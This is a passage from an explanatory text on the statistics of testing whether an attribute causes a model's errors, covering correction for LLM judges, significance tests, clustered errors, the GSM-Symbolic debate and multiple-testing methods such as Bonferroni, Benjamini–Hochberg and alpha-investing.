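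The benchmark is an easier test of the slope rule than ordinary data would be, because the researchers corrected every detector error that fell outside the known weaknesses. This removed the scattered errors that produce slopes by chance, so an F1 of 0.77 is weak evidence about how many false hypotheses would pass on a normal dataset.

### Errors that are not errors

The judgement of whether the model was wrong can also be mistaken, as it often was on ImageNet. Sometimes the problem is the list of permitted answers. In the CelebA test, the model often answered "artifact", meaning a man-made object, when it should have answered "person". A photograph of a woman in a hat shows both. The lift for hats is real in that the model does answer "artifact" more often for them, but collecting more pictures of hats would be an odd fix when the question allows only one answer.

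Free-form text often has no single reference answer, so analysts commonly ask a second language model to judge it. If the judge is equally accurate on examples with and without the attribute, its mistakes only shrink the gap between their measured error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If a model answered 60% of long questions and 80% of short ones correctly, this judge would accept 66% and 78% of its answers, so the 20-point gap would be measured as 12 points.

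Judges rarely make both kinds of mistake at the same rate. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether two small language models had responded unsafely to prompts from a safety benchmark. One of the researchers scored 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 80% of them (kappa 0.598). The judge caught 73 of the 96 failures and wrongly flagged 17 of the 104 acceptable responses. Because the 23 missed failures and 17 false alarms nearly cancel, the judge labeled 45% of the responses as failures, close to the researcher's 48%.

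The judge's mistakes don't necessarily cancel out within a slice. The judge had labeled all 17 false alarms as failures to refuse a harmful request. Any attribute common among such responses, perhaps that the request only sounds dangerous, would look like a cause of failure.

The 200 responses also can't have been typical of the experiment, where the judge flagged only 7.5% of one model's responses and 0.6% of the other's. A judge that wrongly flags 16% of acceptable responses would flag about 16% of all responses even if the models never failed. An audit has to use a random sample of the examples in the test.

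A judge can have high agreement and still be unsafe to use without correction. In simulations from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), a biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 on yes-or-no outcomes produced false positives about 37% of the time, compared with 5% for a sound test. For ratings on a scale, the risk of false positives was greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. Noise tends to hide a judge's bias, so a more consistent judge with the same bias can produce a very small p-value.

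Arawjo illustrates the problem using 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. Six language models graded the essays, and their average grades agreed well with those of trained human raters (a weighted kappa of 0.66 on the sample). Essay quality differed significantly between topics according to the models' grades (p = 0.0002), but not according to the human grades for all 860 essays (p = 0.47). The models had graded essays on one topic too high and those on another slightly too low.

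### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Hand-labelling everything would solve these problems, but few projects can afford it. Hand-labelling only a sample and ignoring the automatic labels gives sound but imprecise estimates. Several statistical methods combine the sample's hand labels with the automatic labels.

The simplest corrects for the judge's known error rates:

corrected accuracy = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

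With the judge above, an acceptance rate of 66% gives (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 60%, the true figure. Lee and colleagues add a confidence interval that accounts for sensitivity and specificity also being estimates. In one of their examples, this judge accepts 30% of answers, and narrowing the interval to ten points takes about 200 hand-labelled answers even if the judge has scored an unlimited number. They recommend a small pilot to find which kind of answer contributes more uncertainty, then devoting more of the labelling to that kind.

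This formula still works if the new data contain a different mix of right and wrong answers, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they don't always do. The error rates from Broadwater and Broadwater's 200 responses, for example, give an impossible failure rate of about minus 15% when applied to the 7.5% that their judge flagged. An analyst comparing two groups therefore needs to check that the judge is equally accurate on both, or estimate its accuracy separately for each.

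Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, doesn't need sensitivity and specificity at all. In its basic form,

corrected rate = judge's rate on all examples + (human rate − judge's rate) on the hand-labelled examples

Suppose a judge marks 18% of 1,000 long answers as wrong. In a random 100 of them, it marks 20 as wrong and a person marks 15. The judge's rate is five points too high in that sample, so the corrected error rate is 13%. Correcting the rate for short answers in the same way, with their own hand-labelled sample, removes any bias toward one group. The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in the five-point adjustment, so subtracting the bias as if it were known exactly and then running an ordinary test gives false confidence.

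Arawjo adapted nine common statistical tests to this method. On the essays, with 30 hand-graded per topic, the corrected p-value was 0.31. Across 300 random selections of essays to hand-grade, the corrected test found a difference 5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Arawjo advises labelling at least 30 randomly chosen examples in each group. The analyst must also tune the judge on other data, because a judge adjusted to fit the hand-labelled examples will look more accurate than it is.

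The saving in labour is moderate. If *n* is the number of hand-labelled examples in a group, *N* the total number, and ρ the correlation between judge and human, the hand labels are worth roughly

*n* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*))

With 300 examples and a judge whose ρ² is 0.4, 30 hand labels are worth 47. The judge in Broadwater and Broadwater's sample had a ρ² of about 0.36, so 100 hand labels would be worth at most 156. Arawjo considers a judge not worth using if its ρ² is below about 0.2.

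The same arithmetic can correct attribute labels if the analyst compares how common the attribute is among the errors and among the correct answers. In the sticker example, the labelling program flags 48% of the model's 120 errors and 29% of its 880 correct answers. Hand-checking a random sample of the errors and another of the correct answers would show, within sampling error, that the true share is 20% in both, and the false lift would disappear. The road-sign classifier made only 110 errors, so its developers could label all of them by hand, along with a few hundred correct answers. The labellers should see the errors and correct answers mixed together, without knowing which are which.

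## Testing one attribute chosen in advance

Once every photograph is labeled as day or night and the model's answer for it is marked right or wrong, testing the night hypothesis takes only four counts. The developers planned to compare night photographs with day photographs of the same type of sign. This example assumes that the day and night drives passed the same mix of signs, so one table is enough.

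| | Wrong | Right | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| Day | 90 | 810 | 900 | 10% |
| All | 110 | 890 | 1,000 | 11% |

### The size of the gap

The lift of 10 points means ten extra errors per hundred night photographs. The risk ratio, which is the error rate inside the slice divided by the rate outside it, is 2.0. This ratio doesn't measure how common errors are, since a classifier that misreads 0.2% of night signs and 0.1% of day signs also has a ratio of 2.0.

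The odds ratio divides the odds of an error (wrong answers per right answer) at night, 20/80, by the odds by day, 90/810, which gives 2.25. People often read an odds ratio as a risk ratio. The two are close when errors are rare, but for error rates of 80% and 40% the risk ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 6.

The odds ratio is useful because it stays about the same even when errors and correct answers are sampled at different rates. If the developers hand-label all 110 errors but only 300 of the 890 correct answers, about 27 of those 300 will be night photographs, and the odds ratio is still (20/90) / (27/273), or about 2.25. The error rate among the hand-labelled night photographs would be 20 out of 47, or 43%, which is too high because most of the correct answers were left out. To estimate the real rate, the developers would have to scale the correct answers back up.

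### Whether chance could explain it

The usual test for two error rates divides the lift by its standard error, the typical size of the lift that chance alone would produce:

*z* = lift / √( *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) )

Here *p* is the overall error rate, 0.11, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The standard error is 3.3 percentage points, so *z* is about 3.03. If night is unrelated to the errors, the probability of a *z* at least that far from zero in either direction is about 0.0024.

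A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true lift:

lift ± 1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

With *p*₁ = 0.20 and *p*₂ = 0.10, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.9 to 18.1 points. Its standard error is larger, at 4.1 points, because the interval doesn't assume that both groups share one error rate. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) describes the 95% as a property of the method, which captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies run to a fixed plan. That guarantee no longer holds if an analyst looks at many intervals and reports one because it excludes zero.

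The interval is more useful to the developers than the p-value because they decided beforehand not to act on a gap of less than five points, and the interval includes gaps of two to four points. A test of whether the true lift exceeds five points gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.11. So there is strong evidence that the classifier does worse at night, but much weaker evidence that it does worse by enough to matter.

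### Choosing a test

| Test | When it fits | Two-sided p-value for the road signs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-proportion test | Right-or-wrong outcomes, with plenty of errors in both groups | 0.0024 |
| Fisher's exact test | Right-or-wrong outcomes with small counts | 0.0061 |
| Permutation test | Any measure of the gap, or data with a structure the shuffle must respect | 0.0042 |
| Welch's t-test | Outcomes on a continuous scale, such as a loss | 0.017 |

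The two-proportion test relies on the normal distribution, or bell curve, which fits badly when there are few errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars based on this approximation are too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred examples. In the extreme case where a classifier is tested on ten night photographs and gets them all right, the ordinary formula gives an error rate between 0% and 0%, while the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives a range of 0% to 28%.

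Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. It takes the totals as given (110 errors, 100 night photographs) and counts the ways of distributing the errors. The probability that exactly *k* of them fall on night photographs is

C(110, *k*) × C(890, 100 − *k*) / C(1000, 100)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Adding up the probabilities for 20 or more gives 0.0037, the "roughly 0.004" from the start of the analysis. The two-sided version also adds every outcome on the other side that is no more likely than 20 errors, which here means three or fewer, and arrives at 0.0061. With 1,000 photographs the choice between Fisher's test and the two-proportion test changes nothing. In a small sample it can change a lot. If a classifier gets three of ten night photographs and five of 90 day photographs wrong, the two-proportion test gives 0.007 and Fisher's test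 0.031.

A permutation test estimates a p-value by shuffling. A program shuffles the "night" labels among the 1,000 photographs, computes the lift, and repeats this 10,000 times. About 42 of the shuffles will produce a lift of at least ten points in either direction. For a simple table, this is nearly the same calculation as Fisher's test, but the two differ slightly in which results they count as extreme. Three night errors are less likely than twenty but make a smaller gap, so Fisher's test counts them and the permutation test doesn't. Shuffling also works for other statistics, such as a difference in medians or the steepest slope in GH-ESD. The program can also shuffle labels only among photographs of the same type of sign, which is the comparison the developers planned.

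### When the outcome is a number

Counting errors ignores how confident the model was. A classifier that gives the correct sign a probability of 51% counts as right, just like one that gives it 99%. Log loss distinguishes the two because it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. It is zero when that probability is 1 and 0.69 when it is one half.

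Welch's t-test compares the average loss in two groups without assuming that the losses are equally spread out in both:

*t* = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √( σ₁²/*n*₁ + σ₂²/*n*₂ )

Here μ is a group's average loss and σ² its variance, the average squared distance from that mean. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, use this test in Slice Finder, a program that searches for weak slices, and pair it with a standardised effect size:

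φ = √2 × (μ₁ − μ₂) / √( σ₁² + σ₂² )

An effect size of 1 means the averages are about one standard deviation apart. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Suppose the road-sign classifier's loss averages 0.60 at night, with a standard deviation of 0.9, and 0.40 by day, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Then *t* is 2.15, the p-value is about 0.03, and φ is 0.25. With ten times as many photographs and the same averages, *t* would rise to 6.8 and φ would stay at 0.25, because the group sizes appear only in the formula for *t*.

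Chung and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its average log loss is 0.41 for men and 0.45 for people in professional occupations, but the effect size is larger for men, at 0.28 compared with 0.18 for professionals. This is because each group is compared with everyone outside it. Women have a loss of 0.22, while people outside the professions have a loss of about 0.34.

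A few confident mistakes can dominate a small group's average log loss. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of one in a thousand, the loss is 6.9, ten times the loss at a probability of one half. Some of these apparent mistakes may be labeling errors. It is sensible to test the error rate too, and to decide beforehand which of the two results counts.

### Why the size and the p-value both belong in the report

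A p-value depends on both the size of a gap and the amount of data, which is why the one-point gap in the imaginary test of 100,000 photographs had nearly the same p-value as the ten-point gap in 1,000. If a table lists only p-values, readers can't tell a small gap from a large one.

Reporting the lift alone has the opposite problem, because it doesn't show how strong the evidence is. Two errors on ten night photographs give the same 20% error rate as 20 errors on 100 but are much weaker evidence. The four counts are the most useful thing to publish, because readers can compute every other number from them, including tests the analyst didn't run. If there is room for only one summary, the lift with its interval shows both the size and the uncertainty.

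### How many examples a test needs

For two groups of equal size, the number of examples required in each is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × ( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ) / lift²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided threshold of 0.05 and 0.84 to a power of 80%. Detecting a difference between 20% and 10% takes 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 photographs per group. Detecting a difference between 15% and 10%, which the developers chose as the smallest gap worth acting on, takes about 680 per group, but they have only 100 night photographs.

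When the groups differ in size, the smaller one limits the test's power. If the true error rates are 20% at night and 10% by day, 100 night and 900 day photographs give a power of roughly 68% with the interval's standard error and about 80% with the two-proportion test. The two-proportion test has more power here because its pooled standard error is smaller when the smaller group has the higher error rate, so a smaller observed gap is significant. Adding unlimited day photographs would reduce the interval's standard error only from 4.1 to 4.0 points. Adding another hundred night photographs instead would reduce it to 3.0 and raise the power from 68% to about 91%.

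*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes this kind of calculation and a simulation for cases where the two sets of results are linked. It cites a 2020 finding by Card and colleagues that typical test sets in language research are too small to reliably detect many of the differences that papers report as significant.

### Why a non-significant result doesn't clear an attribute

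Suppose the classifier had got 14 night photographs wrong instead of 20. The lift would be four points, with a p-value of about 0.21 and a 95% interval from −3 to 11 points. This result wouldn't show that darkness makes no difference, because the data would be consistent with a classifier that does slightly better at night or one whose error rate doubles. The test would also probably miss a modest weakness, since it would reach significance only about 36% of the time if the true error rates were 15% and 10%.

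To conclude that a gap is negligible, an analyst needs an equivalence test, which assumes the gap is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. Patra and Jha stress that the analyst must first set the limit for "too small to matter." The analyst then checks whether a 90% interval for the gap lies wholly inside that limit, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 0.05 level. With 14 night errors, the 90% interval runs from −2 to 10 points, which extends beyond a limit of five. If the developers had tested 1,000 night and 9,000 day photographs and found error rates of 10.5% and 10%, the interval would run from −1.2 to 2.2 points. They could then say that any difference in error rate between night and day is smaller than the one they care about. They still couldn't say that darkness has no effect, because larger signs in the night photographs could be offsetting it.

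### Photographs from the same drive

These calculations all assume that each photograph is independent evidence. But photographs from a single drive share a camera, a windscreen and a route, and may show the same sign from several distances, so their errors tend to be correlated.

Suppose the photographs come in groups of ten, each from one drive, and the errors within a drive have a correlation of 0.2. At night this means that if the classifier gets one photograph wrong, the chance that it gets another from the same drive wrong is 36% instead of 20%. When a whole drive is either day or night, the variance of the lift grows by a factor called the design effect:

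design effect = 1 + (group size − 1) × correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

The standard error grows by a factor of 1.67, the square root of 2.8. The *z* falls from 3.03 to 1.81, and the p-value rises from 0.0024 to about 0.07. The interval widens to between −3.5 and 23.5 points. The night photographs come from only ten drives and are equivalent to about 36 independent ones.

The correlation is rarely known in advance, so analysts estimate its effect from the data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for every pair of examples in the same group:

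SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores of two different examples from one group, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. When examples in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller, who works at Anthropic, computed the clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was about three times the ordinary one, so the average score is about as precise as one from 1,000 unrelated questions. The clustered error was nearly twice the ordinary one on MGSM, which translates 250 mathematics questions into several languages, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

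With only ten night drives, even a clustered standard error is unreliable, so a permutation test that shuffles the "day" and "night" labels among whole drives is safer. Another option is to resample whole groups, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with the paraphrases of each question. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

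Grouping can also make a comparison more precise. If each drive contains both blurred and sharp photographs, the analyst can compare them within the drive, which largely cancels out whatever those photographs have in common. The correlation that widens the interval for night can then narrow the interval for blur.

### Several answers to one question

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Evaluators therefore often ask each question several times. Ten answers to each of 100 long questions give 1,000 results, but the sample still contains only 100 long questions.

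Miller separates two sources of variance. One is the luck of which questions are in the test, and the other is the randomness of the answers. If each question gets *K* answers, the variance of the average score over *n* questions is

( variance between questions + average variance within a question / *K* ) / *n*

Asking each question more times reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, which makes the first part 1/12 and the second 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

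In this example, the correct standard error for 100 questions answered ten times each is 3.2 points. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent would give 1.6. The correlation between two answers to the same question is 1/3, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × 1/3 = 4, which likewise doubles the standard error from 1.6 to 3.2. Asking 1,000 different questions once each would reduce the correct standard error to 1.6 points.

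The simplest remedy is to average the scores of the answers to each question and treat the question as the unit of analysis. To test whether long questions cause more errors, the analyst runs Welch's t-test on those averages, comparing long questions with short ones. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, to remove the randomness. Lowering it changes the model under test, and the model may then always get a question right that it used to get right 60% of the time. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions.

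### The GSM-Symbolic dispute

These problems all arose in a debate about whether language models can reason. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, and turned each into a template with changeable names and numbers. They generated 50 variants from each template, 5,000 in all, and tested 25 models on the originals and the variants. Most models scored lower on the variants. The researchers argued that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. In the terms used here, the attribute is being a fresh variant, and the claim is that this attribute causes more errors.

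Their significance test treated the 50 variant sets as 50 scores and checked whether the average differed from the model's score on the originals. The difference was significant for nearly every model they plotted. But the test treats the score on the originals as exact, although it comes from only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 88% on the originals and averaged 82.1% on the variants, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points between sets. Dividing the 5.9-point gap by 3.4/√50 gives a *t* of about 12, which looks overwhelming. However, the 88% has a standard error of about 3.2 points, and including it reduces the ratio to 1.8.

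Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, applied Fisher's exact test to each model's published scores. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. They also looked for a trend across models with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the score gaps by size and checks whether they mostly go in one direction. They used one model per family because related models tend to fail alike. The p-value was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that extensive testing would add little to their main point, but accepted that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions.

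Fisher's test was not ideal here either, since it treats 50 variants of one question as unrelated. Ivanova and colleagues couldn't do better because they had no results for individual questions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, obtained those results by rerunning 20 of the models. They used a mixed model, a regression that gives each template its own baseline difficulty and estimates how much being a variant changes the odds of a correct answer. To measure the uncertainty, they resampled whole templates 2,000 times. Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants, but after correcting for having run 20 tests, the difference remained significant only for Microsoft's phi-2.

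| Model | Originals right | Variants right | Change in points | Odds ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | −20.3 | 0.23 (0.13 to 0.39) | < 0.001 |
| gemma-2b | 19% | 12.0% | −7.0 | 0.42 (0.22 to 0.91) | 0.030 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77% | 69.9% | −7.1 | 0.48 (0.21 to 1.07) | 0.078 |
| gemma-2-27b-it | 90% | 87.6% | −2.4 | 0.58 (0.14 to 1.81) | 0.378 |

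The second and third rows show almost the same drop but fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold, so "8 of 20" doesn't mean that eight models have the weakness and twelve don't. The interval in the last row includes both a large drop and an improvement. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, which is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than 19 independent results would be because every model answered versions of the same 100 questions.

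For phi-2, the overall percentages give an odds ratio of 0.44, while the mixed model gives 0.23. The mixed model's figure is the change in odds for a given question. The overall percentages average over easy and hard questions, which pulls their ratio towards 1.

The experiment is limited by having only 100 original questions. If a model gets 80% of them right, a comparison that ignores which variants came from which question has an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy only if the drop is about 11 points or more. Pairing each question with its variants helps, but the study needed more templates. Generating 500 variants per template instead of 50 would barely help, just as more day photographs barely help the road-sign test.

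The rerun also revealed a problem that no significance test on the published scores could have caught. In the original results, five models have exactly the same variant score and spread as their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained further to follow requests. One is gemma-7b, whose 24-point drop Ivanova and colleagues found significant. In the rerun, it dropped by 0.3 points. Another is Llama-3-8B, the only model that had appeared to do better on the variants. In the rerun, it did significantly worse on them. Długosz and colleagues think their scores differ from the original ones mainly because the model versions changed, but a copying error seems more likely for these five models.

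Even a significant drop doesn't prove that a model fails because a question is new. The variants contain larger numbers than the originals, and when Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, the drop stopped being significant in four of the eight models. Ivanova and colleagues examined one template whose original numbers were 62, 31, 8 and 9. In its variants, the total is between 100 and 500. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 86.6% of the time with numbers near the originals and 82.1% of the time with the larger ones, a difference of 4.5 points from arithmetic alone.

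All the models in the original experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and later work suggests that some real weakness remained. *GSM-SEM* (2026) changes the meaning of GSM8K questions as well as their names and numbers. It tested 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4. Eleven did significantly worse under the loosest of the filter's six settings, and all 14 did under the three strictest.

The largest drops in the original study came from a different attribute, an irrelevant remark added to the question. One problem about counting kiwis mentions that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. Ivanova and colleagues found this drop significant for every model. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a March 2026 repeat of the test on OpenAI's GPT-4o and two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The large drop reappeared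 on the full set of questions, but it shrank drastically without the ambiguous questions, where a careful reader might also think the remark mattered. The p-values had been tiny because the gap was real, but many of the "errors" were defensible readings of the question.

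## Testing many attributes on the same errors

A p-value of 0.0024 for night is strong evidence against chance if night was the only attribute the developers tested. Suppose instead they had labelled the 1,000 photographs for 40 attributes, such as rain, glare and the make of the camera, and tested each one. Even if none of the 40 was related to the errors, a 5% threshold would produce two false findings on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

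The count has to include attributes that the developers looked at and dropped. Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration*, gave people census data and a tool for drawing charts. Within minutes everyone had found several "insights", and almost nobody had run a statistical test. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose counting every chart of a subgroup as a test unless the user declares it purely descriptive. With four such charts, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false discovery is 18.5%.

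Naming an attribute in advance reduces the number of tests to correct for. The road-sign plan named only one test, so night needs no correction for 39 other attributes that someone tried later out of curiosity. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, applies similar logic to product experiments at Spotify. If an experiment tracks two measures that could justify releasing a feature and ten that could only block it, only the first two count toward the correction. The calculations that follow instead treat night as one of 40 candidates.

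### Limiting the chance of any false finding

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 40 attributes, the threshold is 0.05/40, or 0.00125, and the result for night is not significant. The probability of at least one false finding across all the tests is called the family-wise error rate. It is never more than the sum of the probabilities of a false finding in each test, so here it is at most 5%, however the attributes are related.

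The correction makes real weaknesses harder to detect. The result for night would need 21 errors instead of 17 to be significant, and a classifier with true error rates of 20% at night and 10% by day makes that many only about 44% of the time. Restoring 80% power would take roughly twice as many photographs in each group as a single test needs. Holm's method recovers a little of the lost power while giving the same guarantee as Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39, and so on until one is above its threshold. Even if night had the second-smallest p-value, it would still not be significant, because its p-value is above 0.05/39, or 0.00128.

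Bonferroni also gives usable confidence intervals, which Schultzberg considers one of its main attractions. The analyst replaces each 95% interval with a 99.875% one. The interval for night then runs from −3 to 23 points. The probability that all 40 intervals contain their true lifts is at least 95%.

### Limiting the share of false findings

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed a more lenient target in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*. If an audit reports *R* attributes and *V* of those reports are false, the false discovery rate is the average of *V*/*R* over repetitions of the audit, with *V*/*R* set to zero when the audit reports nothing.

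In their procedure, the analyst sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with *k* × *q*/*m*, where *q* is the permitted false discovery rate. The analyst then finds the largest *k* for which the p-value is at or below this threshold, and reports the attributes with the *k* smallest p-values. Suppose the five smallest of the 40 p-values are as follows, and the other 35 are above 0.05.

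| Rank | Attribute | p-value | Threshold for *q* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sign partly hidden | 0.0004 | 0.00125 |
| 2 | Night | 0.0024 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | Blur | 0.0041 | 0.00375 |
| 4 | Rain | 0.0048 | 0.005 |
| 5 | Wide-angle lens | 0.021 | 0.00625 |

The procedure reports the first four attributes. Blur misses its threshold but is included because rain, one rank lower, meets its threshold. Bonferroni and Holm would both report only the hidden signs.

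At a cutoff of 0.005, 40 unrelated attributes would produce 40 × 0.005, or 0.2, false findings on average. Four attributes passed, so the estimated false share is 0.2/4, or 5%. Whether night passes therefore depends on the other attributes' p-values. If night had the smallest p-value and the others were much larger, the threshold for night would be 0.00125, and it would fail.

Night, in second place, barely passes, and only with the two-proportion test. Fisher's exact test gave 0.0061, which would meet the threshold only in fifth place or lower. The developers therefore have to choose the test before they see the results. The 5% is an average over many audits, so the false share in a single audit can be higher. If one of these four attributes is false, it is 25%.

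Bonferroni is valid however the tests are related, but the guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg holds only when the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. A variant called Benjamini–Yekutieli is valid under any dependence. It divides the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/40, about 4.3, which would lower the threshold for night to 0.0006.

An attribute that fails a correction for multiple testing may still be related to performance. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) tested 60 pairings of a type of prompt edit with a type of task. Eleven had p-values below 0.05, and two of these remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. If no pairing were related to performance, chance alone would put about three below 0.05, so several of the nine that failed the correction probably are related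 to it. Gong and Wen keep those nine as leads for further study and draw no conclusions from them alone.

### When a false alarm costs more than a miss

Which error rate to control depends on what the developers will do with a finding. Benjamini–Hochberg makes sense if they will read through a few dozen photographs for each reported attribute, because a false finding wastes an hour, while a missed one leaves a weakness in place. If each finding will start a data-collection campaign, a single false alarm is expensive, so limiting the family-wise error rate is safer.

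Schultzberg prefers Bonferroni for product experiments because one false finding can lead a team to release a useless feature. Schultzberg also argues that tolerating some false discoveries is especially risky when most changes have no effect, and cites an estimate that about 70% of effects tested in online experiments are null.

When none of the attributes in an audit matters, every finding is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate, as Benjamini and Hochberg note. Controlling either rate then gives a false alarm in about 5% of audits. If 90 out of 100 audits contain no real pattern, four or five of those 90 will report a false one under either method. The methods differ mainly when some attributes do matter, because their small p-values loosen the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for the other attributes.

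Refinements of Bonferroni may help less than their reputation suggests. In simulations and an analysis of 1,296 Spotify experiments, Schultzberg found that Holm's method and a more powerful related method increased the approval rate for product changes by about four to five percentage points. The gain almost vanished when few measures had really changed, which is probably the usual situation when testing many suspected causes.

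### Alpha-investing and Slice Finder

Benjamini–Hochberg requires all the p-values before it can declare any of them significant, and Bonferroni requires the number of tests. A program that builds combinations of attributes as it searches can't provide either in advance. *Alpha-Investing* (Foster and Stine, 2008) presents a method that treats the permitted error as a budget.

With a target of 5%, the budget usually starts at 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. Before each test, the analyst chooses a threshold *a*. If the p-value is at most *a*, the attribute counts as a finding and the budget grows by up to 0.05. Otherwise, the budget shrinks by *a*/(1 − *a*). Testing stops when the budget runs out.

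The order of the tests therefore matters. In one version from Zhao and colleagues, the analyst stakes the same amount on every test. With a stake of 0.0047, the starting budget runs out after ten failures. Night, with a p-value of 0.0024, would pass, but the developers never get to test it if ten other attributes fail first. Zhao and colleagues also suggest staking less on small slices, which are unlikely to produce small p-values.

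Alpha-investing controls the marginal false discovery rate, which is the average number of false findings divided by the average number of findings plus a small constant. Foster and Stine call this a weaker criterion than the false discovery rate, and *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) shows that the two can be very different when results vary a lot. Suppose a procedure reports only one pattern, a false one, in half of audits and 99 real patterns in the other half. The false discovery rate is 50%, but false patterns make up only 1% of all findings, so the marginal rate is about 1%.

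Slice Finder, the 2018 program from Chung and colleagues, uses alpha-investing to search for combinations such as "country is Germany and sex is male". It first divides numbers such as age into ranges, then computes the effect size φ for every slice defined by a single attribute. Slices below a cutoff, which was 0.4 in several of the experiments, are set aside. The program sorts the others with large slices first, runs Welch's t-test on each, and reports the significant ones. It doesn't subdivide the slices it has reported, but it adds one more attribute to each of the remaining slices and repeats the process until it has as many slices as the user requested.

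Chung and colleagues stake the whole budget on every test because they expect most of the real weaknesses to be in the large slices, which are tested first. If the first test is not significant, no budget is left for the others.

The effect-size cutoff creates a problem that Chung and colleagues don't discuss. Slice Finder uses a slice's errors to decide whether it meets the cutoff, but deducts nothing from the budget for slices that fall below it. For a slice of 25 examples in a large dataset, an effect size of 0.4 implies a *t* of about 0.4 × √25, or 2, if losses vary equally inside and outside the slice. That is significant at the 5% level in Slice Finder's one-sided test, so the test removes almost no slices that pass the cutoff. Among 1,000 slices of this size that are unrelated to the model's errors, roughly 25 would pass both checks. The problem mostly affects small slices, because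 chance almost never produces an effect of 0.4 in slices of 100 or more.

Chung and colleagues compared alpha-investing with Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg on their census data. They report that alpha-investing and Benjamini–Hochberg had more power than Bonferroni but also a higher false discovery rate, and that alpha-investing identified slices slightly more accurately than the other two. Their description mistakenly compares Benjamini–Hochberg with itself in one sentence, and in another gives Bonferroni a high false discovery rate, which contradicts the rest. They also don't explain how they decided which census slices were false. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for alpha-investing's accuracy, and the method's main advantage is that it can run during a search.

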